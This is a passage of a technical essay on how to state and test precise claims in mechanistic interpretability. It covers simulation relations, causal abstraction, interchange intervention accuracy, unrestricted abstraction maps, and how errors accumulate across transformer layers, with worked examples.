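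Treating tokens as labels avoids this problem because both systems continue from the same token. If each system draws its own token, the claim needs a probabilistic simulation relation, in which a move leads to a probability distribution over next states. For every pair (s, t) in R and every move of A from s, B must have a move from t with the same label such that the two next states can be drawn jointly, each with its correct probabilities, so that the pair is always in R. An approximate version lets the pair fall outside R with a small fixed probability.

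Suppose the network outputs a double quotation mark with probability 0.90 and a single one with probability 0.10, while the explanation's probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. If the two outputs are drawn jointly so that they match as often as possible, both are double with probability 0.88, both are single with probability 0.10, and they differ with probability 0.02, which is the total variation distance between the two distributions. A probabilistic claim therefore has two tolerances, one for the gap ε between paired observations and one for the probability that a step breaks the pairing.

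### Jenner's diagram

In interpretability, a direct proposal for comparing a computation with its description step by step comes from Jenner (2023), in *Research agenda: Formalizing abstractions of computations*. Jenner models a computation as a set of memory states and a function f that performs one step. An abstraction map α discards part of each memory state. The abstraction is consistent if there is an abstract step g such that, for every memory state m,

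g(α(m)) = α(f(m)).

Mathematicians draw this as a square with two routes from m to the next abstract state. One route applies the real step to m and then abstracts the result, while the other abstracts m first and then applies the abstract step. The diagram "commutes" if both routes always give the same abstract state.

Suppose a four-digit counter goes up by 7 at each step and wraps around after 9999. If α keeps only the last digit, the diagram commutes, because adding 7 to the last digit and dropping any carry gives the next last digit. If α keeps only the first digit, no abstract step works, because 1100 and 1995 both start with 1 but go to 1107 and 2002, which start with different digits. Dehghani states the general rule that an abstract step exists, and is unique, if any two states with the same abstract value move to states that also share an abstract value. This is the deterministic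 version of lumpability.

A commuting diagram is a special case of a simulation relation. The relation pairs every memory state m with α(m), and the observation in both systems is the abstract value. Paired states therefore have the same observation, and when both systems move, their new states are also paired. Since each system has only one possible move from any state, the relation is a simulation in both directions, which makes it a bisimulation.

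Jenner expects most real abstractions to be "leaky", meaning that the diagram commutes only approximately. He suggests that an approximate version would need a distribution over inputs or memory states, and an abstract step that gives probabilities instead of a single result. For example, if all 10,000 readings of the counter are equally likely, the first digit stays the same with probability 0.993 and goes up by one (or from 9 to 0) with probability 0.007. These probabilities describe a single step accurately but a run poorly, because the real digit changes every 142 or 143 steps, while the abstract one changes at random times.

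Later work develops the approximate version in different ways. Gauderis and colleagues require that each component of the network can be reconstructed from its explanation to within a tolerance in a chosen metric. That metric can cover ordinary data or data from interventions on the network. Palumbo and colleagues instead bound the probability that the two routes disagree, which is closer to Jenner's suggestion, although their explanations remain deterministic. *The Critical Horizon* allows approximate lumpability and reports that the penalty for its own results is bounded and typically negligible. A tolerance for each step is still weaker than an approximate simulation relation, which must also keep the gap within ε after many steps.

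### Useless abstractions that satisfy the diagram

Consistency alone does not make an abstraction useful, as Jenner shows with two extreme cases. A full copy of the computation commutes perfectly but simplifies nothing, and an abstraction with a single state commutes because its state cannot change. He proposes to exclude both by requiring the abstraction to be as small as possible and to predict the aspects of the output we care about.

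These requirements still allow a useless abstraction. For example, α could take any memory state, run the rest of the computation and return the final answer. That answer is the same at every point of a run, so the abstract step leaves it unchanged. The diagram commutes, the abstraction stores only the answer, and it predicts the output perfectly. But it doesn't explain how the computation works, because α does the whole computation itself.

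Philosophers have long faced a similar problem in deciding when a physical system implements an algorithm. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) trace one early answer to Putnam in the 1960s. On this view, a mapping from physical states to the states of a computational model should make the system's transitions emulate the model's. It is difficult to say which mappings are admissible, but without restrictions, one could label the successive states of almost any object with the successive states of almost any program. For physical devices, Dehghani requires that each abstract state correspond to a separate region of physical states and that the transitions survive noise.

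The usual safeguard for neural networks is to keep the abstraction map simple. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) warns that the maps allowed by a common definition of causal abstraction "may be highly entangled and provide little intuition" about the network's behaviour. Researchers should therefore state, as part of the claim, which maps they allowed, for example only linear ones.

### Why matching outputs is not enough

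A simulation relation can be uninformative about mechanism even when the step, metric and map are sensible. This follows from Girard and Pappas's theorem that, for two deterministic systems, the simulation metric equals the language metric, which is the largest gap between observations when both systems receive the same labels. They call a system deterministic if it has a single starting state and each state has at most one successor under each label.

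The proof uses the fact that a sequence of labels leads to only one state in a deterministic system. If both systems accept the same sequences, we can pair the two states that each sequence reaches. The next label leads to another such pair, so the condition on matching moves holds. The condition on observations holds with ε equal to the largest gap on any run.

A network's forward pass is deterministic, apart from small rounding differences between machines, and so are most explanations written as programs. If only the output is observed, any explanation whose outputs stay within ε of the network's has an approximate simulation relation with the network at precision ε, however it computes them. Sampling does not reveal the mechanism either if only the tokens are observed, because the text so far determines a language model's state. The theorem does not cover an explanation with several possible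 successors, but any extra distance there comes from having to commit to one successor too early, as the drinks machine Early did, and not from a difference in mechanism.

Here are two programs that take three bits and output whichever value is in the majority:

- **Count** adds the three bits, then outputs 1 if the sum is at least 2 and 0 otherwise.
- **Tiebreak** stores the first bit if it equals the second, and otherwise stores the third. It then outputs the stored bit.

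Tiebreak and Count both take two steps and give the same answer on all eight inputs. Suppose a network runs Tiebreak and a researcher offers Count as the explanation. If only the output is visible, the explanation has a precision of ε = 0, although the network never adds anything up. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes the general point that alignment with a proposed algorithm is necessary but not sufficient for a model to implement it. Gauderis and colleagues likewise distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which is agreement on inputs and outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the internal steps to match.

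One remedy is to observe internal states, as Palumbo and colleagues do component by component. After the first step, the network has stored 1 for both 110 and 111, while Count has reached 2 for 110 and 3 for 111. No map from the stored bit can give both numbers. The best map sends a stored 1 to 2.5 and a stored 0 to 0.5, so ε rises from 0 to 0.5.

Whether this remedy works depends on what else the network keeps. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, add each layer's result to the existing activations instead of replacing them, so the three input bits may still be present after the first step. A map that adds them up would then bring ε back to 0, and because this map is linear, restricting the claimant to linear maps would not exclude it. The problem also occurs with the roles reversed. If the network runs Count and the explanation is Tiebreak, the map "1 if the sum is at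 least 2" recovers the stored bit exactly, but only because the map itself performs the network's second step.

The other remedy is to include interventions among the labels, so that an experimenter can change an internal value during the run. Suppose the network that runs Tiebreak but still carries the three input bits is given the input 111. After the first step, the experimenter sets the leftover input bits to 0 and leaves the stored bit alone. The map now gives a sum of 0, and Count outputs 0 when its sum is set to 0. The network still outputs 1, which refutes the explanation.

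This test needs only the final output, which suits current practice. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) notes that most experiments in mechanistic interpretability can measure a discrepancy in outputs or scores. The theorem of Girard and Pappas still applies, since each intervention leads to a single next state, but the two systems must now also match in their responses to every intervention among the labels.

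## Adding interventions to the comparison

Causal abstraction is the theory behind tests of this kind. It treats the network and the explanation as two causal models, each a set of variables with rules that compute their values from one another. In the network, the variables are the activations. An intervention fixes the values of some variables and leaves the rules for the others unchanged. The explanation is a causal abstraction of the network if matched interventions on the two models have matched effects.

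### Intervening and abstracting in either order

Matching the interventions and their effects takes two maps. The state map τ is an abstraction map from the network's activations to the explanation's variables. The intervention map ω turns an intervention on the network into one on the explanation. Let N(x, i) be the network's activations after a run on input x under intervention i, and let E(x, j) be the values of the explanation's variables after a run on x under intervention j. The requirement is

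τ(N(x, i)) = E(x, ω(i))

for every input x and every allowed intervention i. On the left, we intervene on the network and then abstract the result. On the right, we abstract the intervention and then run the explanation. This is Jenner's commuting square with interventions added, and it covers a whole run instead of a single step.

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, derive ω from τ. For an intervention that fixes some activations and leaves the others free, they apply τ to every network state with those fixed activations. If the results are exactly the explanation's states in which certain variables have certain values, ω maps the intervention to setting those variables to those values. Otherwise the intervention has no counterpart, and the requirement does not apply to it. For example, if τ computes a variable as the average of two activations that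 each lie between 0 and 1, fixing both activations fixes the variable. Fixing only one activation at 1 restricts the variable to the range from 0.5 to 1 without setting its value, so that intervention has no counterpart.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that the equation does not determine where in the network each variable of the explanation is. Constructive abstractions specify this by dividing the activations into separate groups, one for each variable, with τ computing each variable only from its own group. Another group can hold activations that the explanation ignores.

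### Swapping activations between two runs

The theory doesn't specify which interventions to test. An arbitrary number written into a layer has no obvious meaning, so researchers usually insert activations that the network itself produced on a different input, which is called an interchange intervention. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three digits x, y and z. Under the proposed explanation, the network first computes S = x + y and stores z, then adds S and z. Part of the claim is that the activations at some location L hold S.

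Take the base input (1, 2, 3) and the source input (4, 5, 6). The test has four steps:

1. Run the explanation on the source, which gives S = 9.
2. Run the explanation on the base, but set S to 9. The output is 9 + 3 = 12.
3. Run the network on the source and record the activations at L.
4. Run the network on the base, overwrite L with the recorded activations, and read the output.

The network passes if it also outputs 12. An output of 6 would suggest that L has no effect on the answer, and an output of 15 would suggest that L holds the total.

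Passing this one test does not show that L holds x + y. Each source digit is 3 more than the base digit, so replacing any two of them adds 6, and a network that stored y + z at L would also output 1 + 11 = 12. With the source (9, 4, 4), the output is 16 if L holds x + y, 9 if it holds y + z, and 15 if it holds x + z. Geiger and colleagues therefore require agreement for every combination of base and source, which for three digits means 1,000 inputs and a million pairs. If the location that stores z also passes its own version of the test, the explanation is a constructive abstraction of the network.

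The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of tested swaps for which the network and the explanation give the same output:

IIA = (base–source pairs with matching outputs) / (base–source pairs tested).

So 1 − IIA is a disagreement rate p over the distribution of pairs. If every source equals its base, the swaps change nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary agreement on inputs and outputs.

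A perfect score over all possible swaps is achievable in small cases. In *Causal Abstraction* (2023), Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues built a network by hand, with 81 possible inputs, to decide whether two pairs of shapes have the same relation (both equal or both unequal). They checked every allowed intervention, including all 531,441 combinations of one base input and two source inputs, and the network always matched the explanation.

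Trained networks are harder to match to a single explanation. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small until it could add three numbers x, y and z, each from 1 to 10, without error. Because a variable may not have its own neurons, they used distributed alignment search, which trains a rotation of the activations so that swapping a fixed number of the rotated coordinates, here 256, changes the output as the explanation predicts. They could locate each number separately up to layer 4, but only the total at layer 11. In between, x + y scored better than the other two partial sums, probably because the model processes tokens from left to right and has no access to z when it processes y. No partial sum scored perfectly in those layers, so they used different explanations for different inputs.

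The explanation "the model has already added all three numbers" had perfect IIA at every layer, including the early ones where the numbers were still separate. Its only internal variable is the total, so it predicts that every swap will produce the source's answer. Any swap that copies enough information about the source will produce that answer, whether or not the network has added the numbers yet. Pîslar and colleagues call this explanation trivial. An explanation needs at least one swap after which the base input still affects the answer, as z does in the four-step test.

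### Interventions as labels

This becomes a simulation relation if the labels are the prompts, "next step" and every interchange intervention, and each network state is paired with its image under τ. Suppose a swap combines the activations at L from (4, 5, 6) with the remaining activations from (1, 2, 3). The explanation is now in the state S = 9, z = 3, which it would also reach on the ordinary input (4, 5, 3). The network, however, may be in a state that no ordinary input produces, because the activations at L may also depend on the source's 6. The relation must hold in this state too, so the network must still produce 12. Interventions therefore strengthen the claim by adding states at which the two systems have to match.

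The experimenter also needs a concretization map, because "set S to 9" doesn't specify which activations to insert. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* defines its intervention map from the explanation to the network. Interchange interventions can concretize the same value in many ways. The sources (4, 5, 6) and (9, 0, 0) both give S = 9 but may produce different activations at L, and the claim must hold for both.

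Causal abstraction still differs from a simulation relation in two ways. First, τ is a function, so it pairs each network state with at most one state of the explanation. A simulation relation can pair a network state with several, which is useful when an activation is close to the boundary between *low* and *high*, but a function lets the experimenter compute the matching state and work out ω. Second, a simulation relation covers every move from every pair of related states, while IIA is usually an average over sampled swaps and compares only the outputs.

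### Maximum or mean

The error measure of Beckers and colleagues keeps the worst case. Given a distance d between states of the explanation, they take

the maximum, over all inputs x and allowed interventions i, of d(τ(N(x, i)), E(x, ω(i))).

(The full definition also chooses the best way to match the two systems' inputs, which is unnecessary when both receive the same prompts.) If this maximum is at most ε, the explanation has precision ε in the sense used for approximate simulation, with interventions included. The maximum is zero if and only if the abstraction is exact.

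They also examine combining an approximation with an exact abstraction. If someone simplifies an exact explanation, changing its states by at most ε, the error of the result is at most ε. The error can be larger if a researcher first replaces the network with a simpler one, as Somani did before explaining quote closing, and then explains the replacement exactly. In that case, the error between the two networks can be multiplied by up to k, the largest factor by which τ stretches the difference between their activations. With an error of 0.1 and k = 20, the explanation could be off by 2.

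For systems with a probability distribution over inputs, Beckers and colleagues offer weaker measures. One averages the distance over inputs but still takes the worst intervention. Another uses the probability that the distance reaches a chosen threshold, again for the worst intervention. A third also averages over the ways to carry out the same high-level intervention. Their example is setting a room to 70°F, which could be done by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. No heater works that way, and a useful model of the room should not fail because of it.

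In 2023, Geiger and colleagues generalised these choices to a measure of similarity, a distribution over interventions, and a statistic that summarises the results. IIA is the case where the measure is whether the outputs match and the statistic is the mean. One of their examples compares the last digit of a sum with the sum of the two last digits. For 13 + 24 both are 7, but for 17 + 25 the first is 2 and the second is 12. The gap is 10 when the last digits carry and 0 otherwise. If all pairs of last digits are equally likely, a carry happens 45% of the time, so the mean gap is 4.5, even though no pair has that gap. The worst-case gap is 10 and the disagreement rate is 0.45.

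*Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras, 2026) uses both a mean and a maximum to summarize error. Earlier learning methods fixed one environment, meaning a probability distribution over the system's external inputs, and took either the mean or the maximum error over interventions. Felekis and colleagues take the mean over interventions, then the maximum of that mean over all environments within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the observed data. If the distance is zero, only the single fixed environment remains. For a language model, the distance would be how far the prompt distribution could move from the test set before the bound stopped applying.

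Felekis and colleagues' measure compares distributions rather than individual runs. If a network copies a random bit and the explanation flips it, each outputs 1 half the time, so their distributions are identical even though they disagree on every input. A simulation claim could aggregate errors as Felekis and colleagues do, but it would have to compare the two systems on the same input.

The next table applies several summaries to the network that adds three digits. Suppose its explanation fails on 1,000 of the million base–source pairs, all with the same base, so that it fails on this one input with every source.

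| Summary of the disagreement | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean over inputs and swaps (1 − IIA) | 0.001 |
| Mean over inputs, for the worst swap | 0.001 |
| Mean over swaps, for the worst input distribution that gives no input more than 5% | 0.05 |
| Mean over swaps, for the worst input | 1 |

All four values describe the same failures. Neither the IIA of 99.9% nor a maximum over swaps reveals the one input that always fails, since each swap fails on only one input in a thousand. Anyone making a claim therefore has to say whether the error is a maximum or a mean, and what it is taken over.

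A claim about a mean over interventions must also specify their distribution. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* gives the example of swapping each coordinate of the explanation with a fixed probability. A probability of 0.1 tests mild changes and 0.5 tests much more severe ones, so the two scores estimate different quantities, even if their confidence intervals are narrow.

### Causal scrubbing

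In causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, the experimenter replaces activations with ones that should be equivalent according to the explanation, and checks whether the network still behaves as before. Most interchange interventions instead insert a different value to test whether the output changes as predicted. For example, if L holds x + y, replacing the activations at L for the base (1, 2, 3) with those from (3, 0, 8) should leave the output at 6, because S is 3 in both cases.

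In simulation terms, causal scrubbing tests lumpability, which means whether the network states that the explanation merges behave alike. The result is usually the network's average performance over many activation replacements, so it is a sampled score like IIA. Averaging can also hide replacements that make answers worse if others improve them. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* treats causal scrubbing as a borderline case, since it can measure either how faithful a simplified explanation is or how much selected components matter, depending on the reported score.

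### What an unrestricted map can do

All of these measures take τ as given. In practice the claimant chooses it, often by training it to raise the score. Sutter, Minder and colleagues, in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examine what happens when nothing limits that choice. The maps they consider rewrite each layer's activations in new coordinates. The experimenter swaps some of the coordinates, and the inverse map turns the result back into activations. They prove that for any network and any algorithm that meet five conditions, some map of this kind makes the algorithm match the network under every interchange intervention. The conditions are:

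- the set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text;
- no two inputs produce the same activations at any layer;
- at every layer, each possible output has some activations that lead to it;
- the units of the network can be divided among the algorithm's variables in an order that fits the algorithm;
- the network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues argue that these conditions are reasonable in practice. They prove that the second condition holds almost surely for transformers before training, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory because the last layer of some language models cannot produce every output, but this seems to be rare.

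The second and third conditions suggest why such a map exists. The activations identify the input, so a map can recover the input and compute any variable from it. After a swap, the inverse map can return activations that make the network produce the answer the algorithm predicts. The map then carries out the algorithm's computation itself, much as the earlier abstraction map did.

Interventions were supposed to prevent this, but they don't if a claimant can choose any map. Changing only the leftover input bits of the network running Tiebreak refuted the explanation Count. The claimant can reply that "set the sum to 0" also means changing the stored bit, which removes the counterexample. Geiger and colleagues' 2025 paper on computational explanation describes the theorem as a stronger version of the old argument that almost any object implements almost any program. Philosophers had assumed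 that causal requirements would block that argument.

The theorem guarantees only that a map exists. Sutter and colleagues also tested whether training can find one. They compared maps that leave the activations unchanged, linear maps, and nonlinear maps made from small reversible neural networks.

Their first task is like the shape comparison, but with a list of four numbers in place of each shape, and a three-layer network learned it almost perfectly. With linear maps, two of the three candidate algorithms scored much lower at the third layer than at earlier ones, which would normally suggest that the relevant variables are easier to find early in the network. With nonlinear maps, this difference disappeared, and both algorithms scored near the maximum at every layer. With the most complex map, the IIA exceeded 80% even on networks with random weights. The third algorithm, which stores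 a copy of the first list, stayed near 50% with every map. Further experiments suggested that the nonlinear maps were too small for this algorithm.

The second task uses sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should continue with "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the models with 160 million parameters or more learned the task. Yet nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size, and the alignment was perfect on models with random weights. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but a map with eight layers had a near-perfect IIA throughout training, including before the first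 step.

These random models do not satisfy the theorem's last condition, and a worst-case claim would exclude them. Replacing a prompt's coordinates with values from the same prompt changes nothing, so a model that gives the wrong answer on an ordinary run also fails that swap. A relation that had to hold for every swap would therefore fail, while an average over sampled pairs would barely change. The theorem is unaffected because it covers every interchange intervention on a network that solves the task.

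In verification, an engineer can choose any relation R that satisfies the conditions, because the observations are fixed in advance and R is used only to prove a bound on how far they differ. In an interpretability claim, R is a large part of the claim itself. If the claimant can choose R without restriction, the existence of a relation with ε = 0 may still guarantee matching outputs, but it gives almost no information about how the network produces them.

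### Restricting the map or charging for it

The simplest reply is to allow only linear maps, or only maps to individual neurons, which the theorem does not cover. Researchers who accept this restriction assume that networks store the relevant information linearly (or, for the stricter version, in individual neurons). Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly, and allowing only linear maps would rule out correct explanations of those concepts. In their Pythia experiments, the linear maps' score followed the model's own ability during training, as one would hope. But the score was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear hypothesis in this case but admit that they cannot justify this intuition formally.

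A tighter restriction also limits how much the map can magnify. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* defines a representation with one linear map out of the activations and another back into them, neither of which may lengthen any vector. This prevents the claimant from reading a variable off a component of the activations too small to matter. If straight-line distance is used on both sides, it also keeps the factor k of Beckers and colleagues at or below 1, which helps with error bounds. The restriction adds the assumption that the size of an activation reflects its importance.

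Another reply is to allow complicated maps but penalise their complexity. Researchers who train probes (small models that read a variable from a network's activations) have long faced the same problem. They have controlled for how much a probe can memorise, plotted its accuracy against its complexity, and counted the bits needed to describe it. Each approach assumes a suitable measure of complexity, and a single score also requires deciding how much added accuracy justifies added complexity. Sutter and colleagues say that the debate over probes never settled this. Their results suggest a comparison that avoids the trade-off. On the 410-million-parameter model, maps with one or two layers eventually aligned perfectly during training, whereas a near-perfect score before training required a deeper map. A claimant could therefore report the simplest map that works on the trained network alongside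 the simplest one that works on a random network of the same design.

Sutter and colleagues also suggest requiring the map to generalise. When they trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, the IIA was low. But the same kind of map scored perfectly on random models when the test sentences reused the training names. The requirement can therefore rule out a map that computes the algorithm itself only if the test inputs differ enough from the training inputs.

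## How errors accumulate across layers and steps

Most tests of an explanation look at one component at a time. A researcher replaces a single layer with a readable stand-in, or compares one step of a program with one block of the network, and reports the mismatch that component adds, called the one-step error. An approximate simulation relation has to hold for the whole run, and from the second step onwards the two systems start from states that already differ. The accumulated error therefore also depends on whether later steps shrink or magnify that difference.

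### From one step to many

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the most that f can magnify a difference. It is the smallest number L for which

‖f(s) − f(t)‖ ≤ L ‖s − t‖

holds for all s and t in the domain, where ‖s − t‖ is the distance between s and t. Halving a number has L = 0.5, and doubling it has L = 2.

Let f be one step of the network and g one step of the explanation, and suppose a concretization map places the explanation's states in the same space as the activations. The one-step error e is the largest distance between f(t) and g(t). If the two systems are now at s and t, a distance δ apart, their next states are f(s) and g(t). By the triangle inequality,

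‖f(s) − g(t)‖ ≤ ‖f(s) − f(t)‖ + ‖f(t) − g(t)‖ ≤ Lδ + e.

Each step multiplies the old gap by at most L and adds at most e. Two systems that start in the same state are at most e apart after one step, e + Le after two, and

e(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹)

after n. With e = 0.01, the bound is:

| L | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | none |
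| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | none |

When L is below 1, the sum never exceeds e/(1 − L). The pairs of states within that distance then form an approximate simulation relation for runs of any length, because L · e/(1 − L) + e equals e/(1 − L). When L is above 1, the bound grows exponentially, and early errors add the most to it. Over 50 layers with L = 1.1, an error of 0.01 in the first layer can add 1.07 to the final gap, while the same error in the last layer adds only 0.01.

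The bound also depends on the states at which e is measured. The derivation above compares f and g at the states the explanation reaches, and L is the network's constant. If they are compared at the states the network reaches, L is the explanation's constant instead. For the one-unit network from earlier, x′ = 0.25x + 0.75u, the explanation "it stores the last symbol" has a one-step error of 0.25 either way. The network's constant is 0.25, which gives a bound of 0.25/0.75, or about 0.33. The explanation's next state is u whatever its current state is, so its constant is 0 and the bound is 0.25, the tightest precision possible. Interpretability researchers usually record errors on the network's own activations, so they need the explanation's constant.

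The bound also assumes that every error points in the worst direction. With L = 1, fifty errors of 0.01 add up to 0.5 if they all point the same way, but only to about 0.07 if they are at right angles to one another. The measured total error can therefore be far below the bound.

### Incremental stability

Control theorists call a system incrementally stable if any two of its runs under the same inputs draw together, whatever states they started from. Yan, Jiao and colleagues (2016), in *Approximate Bisimulation and Discretization of Hybrid CSP*, define this for systems that follow a differential equation. Any two runs x and y must satisfy

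‖x(t) − y(t)‖ ≤ w(‖x(0) − y(0)‖, t)

for some function w that grows with the starting distance and falls to zero as time passes. Ordinary stability requires all runs to approach one resting point. The incremental version compares runs with each other, which helps when outside inputs make the resting point impossible to find. A common way to prove it is to construct a Lyapunov function of both states, which resembles a simulation function but must keep falling while the states differ.

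The simplest incrementally stable systems have L below 1, since n steps shrink any difference to at most Lⁿ times its original size. But a system with a larger L can also be incrementally stable. Take two numbers, u and v, and at each step replace u with 0.5u + 2v and v with 0.5v. One step can magnify a difference by a factor of 2.1, so multiplying the constants of ten steps gives a bound of about 1,800 times the original difference. The ten steps together actually shrink every difference to 4% of its original size or less, because the difference in v halves at each step and, once it is small, the difference in u shrinks too.

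This condition is useful for abstraction. Pola, Girard and Tabuada (2008) prove in *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for nonlinear control systems* that every incrementally stable system of the kind they study is approximately bisimilar, to any chosen precision, to a symbolic model in which each state stands for a group of real states. The model is finite if the state space is bounded. Girard's construction from sequences of recent inputs, described earlier, relies on the same kind of stability.

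A network that has to store information cannot fully meet the condition. To close a quoted string correctly, a recurrent network must keep its "single quote" and "double quote" states apart until the closing mark arrives, so runs that start from those two states must not converge. Stability around each stored value can be enough to bound the error. Suppose a unit moves halfway to the nearer of 0 and 1 at each step. The states 0.2 and 0.3 move closer together, but 0.4 and 0.6 move apart, to 0.2 and 0.8. If each step also adds an error of up to 0.1, a unit that starts at 0 or 1 stays within 0.2 of that value and never reaches the boundary at 0.5. The claim that the unit stores its initial bit therefore has a precision of ε = 0.2 for runs of any length, although the system as a whole is not incrementally stable.

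A single pass through a language model has a fixed number of layers, so the error only needs to stay bounded over that many layers. With 18 layers, L = 1.1 and e = 0.01, the bound is 0.46. This is a usable number, though whether it is acceptable depends on the size of the activations. It is harder to show that L is close to 1.1.

### Estimates for attention and whole transformers

Attention is the main obstacle. An attention head computes weights from the activations and uses them to average information from different positions in the text. When the activations are large, a small change in them can shift nearly all the weight from one position to another. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) reports that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs, because the bound grows with the length of the text and the size of the activations.

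If the activations are bounded, a finite constant L exists. According to a result used in *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026), L grows with the square root of the sequence length, so it doubles when the text is four times as long. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) treats the restriction to bounded inputs as harmless in practice, since a model has only finitely many possible inputs. However, an error bound over dozens of layers needs L to be close to 1, not just finite.

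Transformers also add each layer's result h(x) to its input activations x. If h has Lipschitz constant L, the standard rule bounds the constant of x + h(x) by 1 + L, which is above 1 whenever L is above 0. The true constant may be lower. For example, if h(x) = −0.5x, the rule gives 1.5, but x + h(x) = 0.5x, so the true constant is 0.5.

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, tried to train language models with a small Lipschitz constant. They removed the normalisation steps, rescaled attention and limited the size of the weights throughout training. They also replaced x + h(x) with a weighted average of x and h(x), which doesn't magnify differences if h doesn't. On Shakespeare's text, a three-layer model with a bound below 2 performed well. On internet text, a model with 145 million parameters and a bound of 10 predicted 21.2% of tokens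 correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary baseline. Matching the baseline required larger weights, which raised the bound to 10²⁶⁴.

With a constant of 10²⁶⁴, no realistic one-step error gives a meaningful bound. The true constant is probably much smaller. Newhouse and colleagues got their figure by adding and multiplying bounds for the separate parts, because the exact constant is computationally hard to find. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, this model's largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 for the baseline. They take this as a sign that the model operates far from the worst case. Worst cases compound in the same way in proofs that cover every input in a set, and using only small sets reduces the problem.

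*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) describes a different design, in which each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1 on a bounded domain. That constant applies only to changes in one token's activations while the rest of the text stays fixed. For changes in the rest of the text, the paper guarantees only that the constant is finite. An imperfect explanation usually introduces errors at every token, so both constants matter.

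These results do not settle whether ordinary trained transformers are stable. A huge upper bound does not show that a network magnifies errors, and nobody has proved a small bound for a competitive language model, so for now researchers have to measure the accumulated error.

### When the error is a disagreement rate

For an explanation with discrete states, such as a list of clauses or a true/false value, one can count disagreements instead of measuring distances. Suppose the explanation has n components, and each one, when given the network's own previous state, disagrees with the network on a fraction p of inputs. On any input where every component agrees with the network, the whole explanation does too. The fraction of inputs on which at least one component disagrees is at most np, so the whole explanation disagrees with the network on at most that fraction.

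With 50 components and p = 0.01, this bound is 0.5, and with 100 it reaches 1 and is uninformative. Palumbo and colleagues prove it for their own framework, along with a tighter bound of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, or about 0.39 for 50 components, which assumes the components fail independently. The true rate can be lower than either figure. If all 50 components fail on the same inputs, the rate is at most 0.01. An earlier mistake may also have no effect on later components.

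### Four tests of a small transformer

To detect such effects, Palumbo and colleagues test components both separately and in sequence. The point after component i has its own abstraction map αᵢ and concretization map γᵢ. They state four axioms, each of which sets a limit on one disagreement rate:

| | The explanation computes component i only | The explanation computes components 1 to i |
|---|---|---|
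| Compare the states after component i | Component equivalence | Prefix equivalence |
| Compare the final outputs | Component replaceability | Prefix replaceability |

Component equivalence is Jenner's square for a single component, starting from the network's own state. Prefix equivalence runs the explanation from the original input, so earlier errors carry over. The replaceability tests use γᵢ to write the explanation's state back into the network, then run the remaining layers and check whether the answer changes.

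The paper's main example is a two-block transformer that decides whether a logic formula is satisfiable. Each formula has ten clauses, such as "x₀ or not x₁", and is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to its five variables makes every clause true. The network is right on 99.76% of test formulas. According to the explanation, the first block parses the text into clauses. In the second block, 34 hidden units check the formula against various assignments, and the final component answers "satisfiable" if any of these units fires.

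The first block's clauses matched the explanation on every test formula, but writing them back into the network changed the final answer on about 4% of formulas. The map γ₁ inserts a typical activation pattern for each clause and fills the other positions with averages, so it loses anything else the network had stored there.

For the hidden units, Palumbo and colleagues tried two readings. The simpler one gives each unit a list of assignments, and the unit fires if any of them satisfies the formula. The other uses small decision trees, which allow exceptions. One unit, for example, fires if the formula is true under TTFFF (the first two variables true, the rest false), unless it is also true under FTFTF. The two readings had these disagreement rates, each the upper end of a 95% confidence interval:

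| | Decision trees | Simple lists |
|---|---|---|
| State of the 34 units | 0.182 | 0.309 |
| Final output | 0.0128 | 0.0029 |

The simple lists match the network's internal state less well than the decision trees do, but they match its output better. In the assignments that Palumbo and colleagues publish for each unit, the simple lists together include all 32 possible assignments, so the explanation based on them solves every formula correctly. It disagrees with the network only when the network is wrong, which happens on about 0.24% of test formulas. Under the decision trees, no unit fires for a formula that only TFTFF or only TTTFT satisfies, so that explanation wrongly classifies the formula as unsatisfiable. The simple lists' better output score shows that they and the network both solve the task, as Count and Tiebreak did, but it is only weak evidence that they solve it in the same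 way.

The output scores also depend on γ₂. The abstraction map counts a unit as firing if its activation is above 0.5, but γ₂ sets a firing unit to 2. Without this amplification, the answer changed on about 25% of formulas for the decision trees and 13.5% for the simple lists.

Palumbo and colleagues then deliberately added errors, replacing each clause in the explanation's first step with a random one 1% of the time. With ten clauses, about 10% of the lists should contain a mistake, and the measured rate was 0.0955. For the decision trees, the prefix equivalence error rose from 0.182 to 0.212 at the hidden units and from 0.0128 to 0.0315 at the output. The component test results for the later steps did not change, because those tests always start from the network's own state. The three component rates add up to a bound of 0.28 on the output error, about nine times the measured 0.0315. Many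 internal mistakes don't affect the output because the last step needs only one firing unit to answer "satisfiable".

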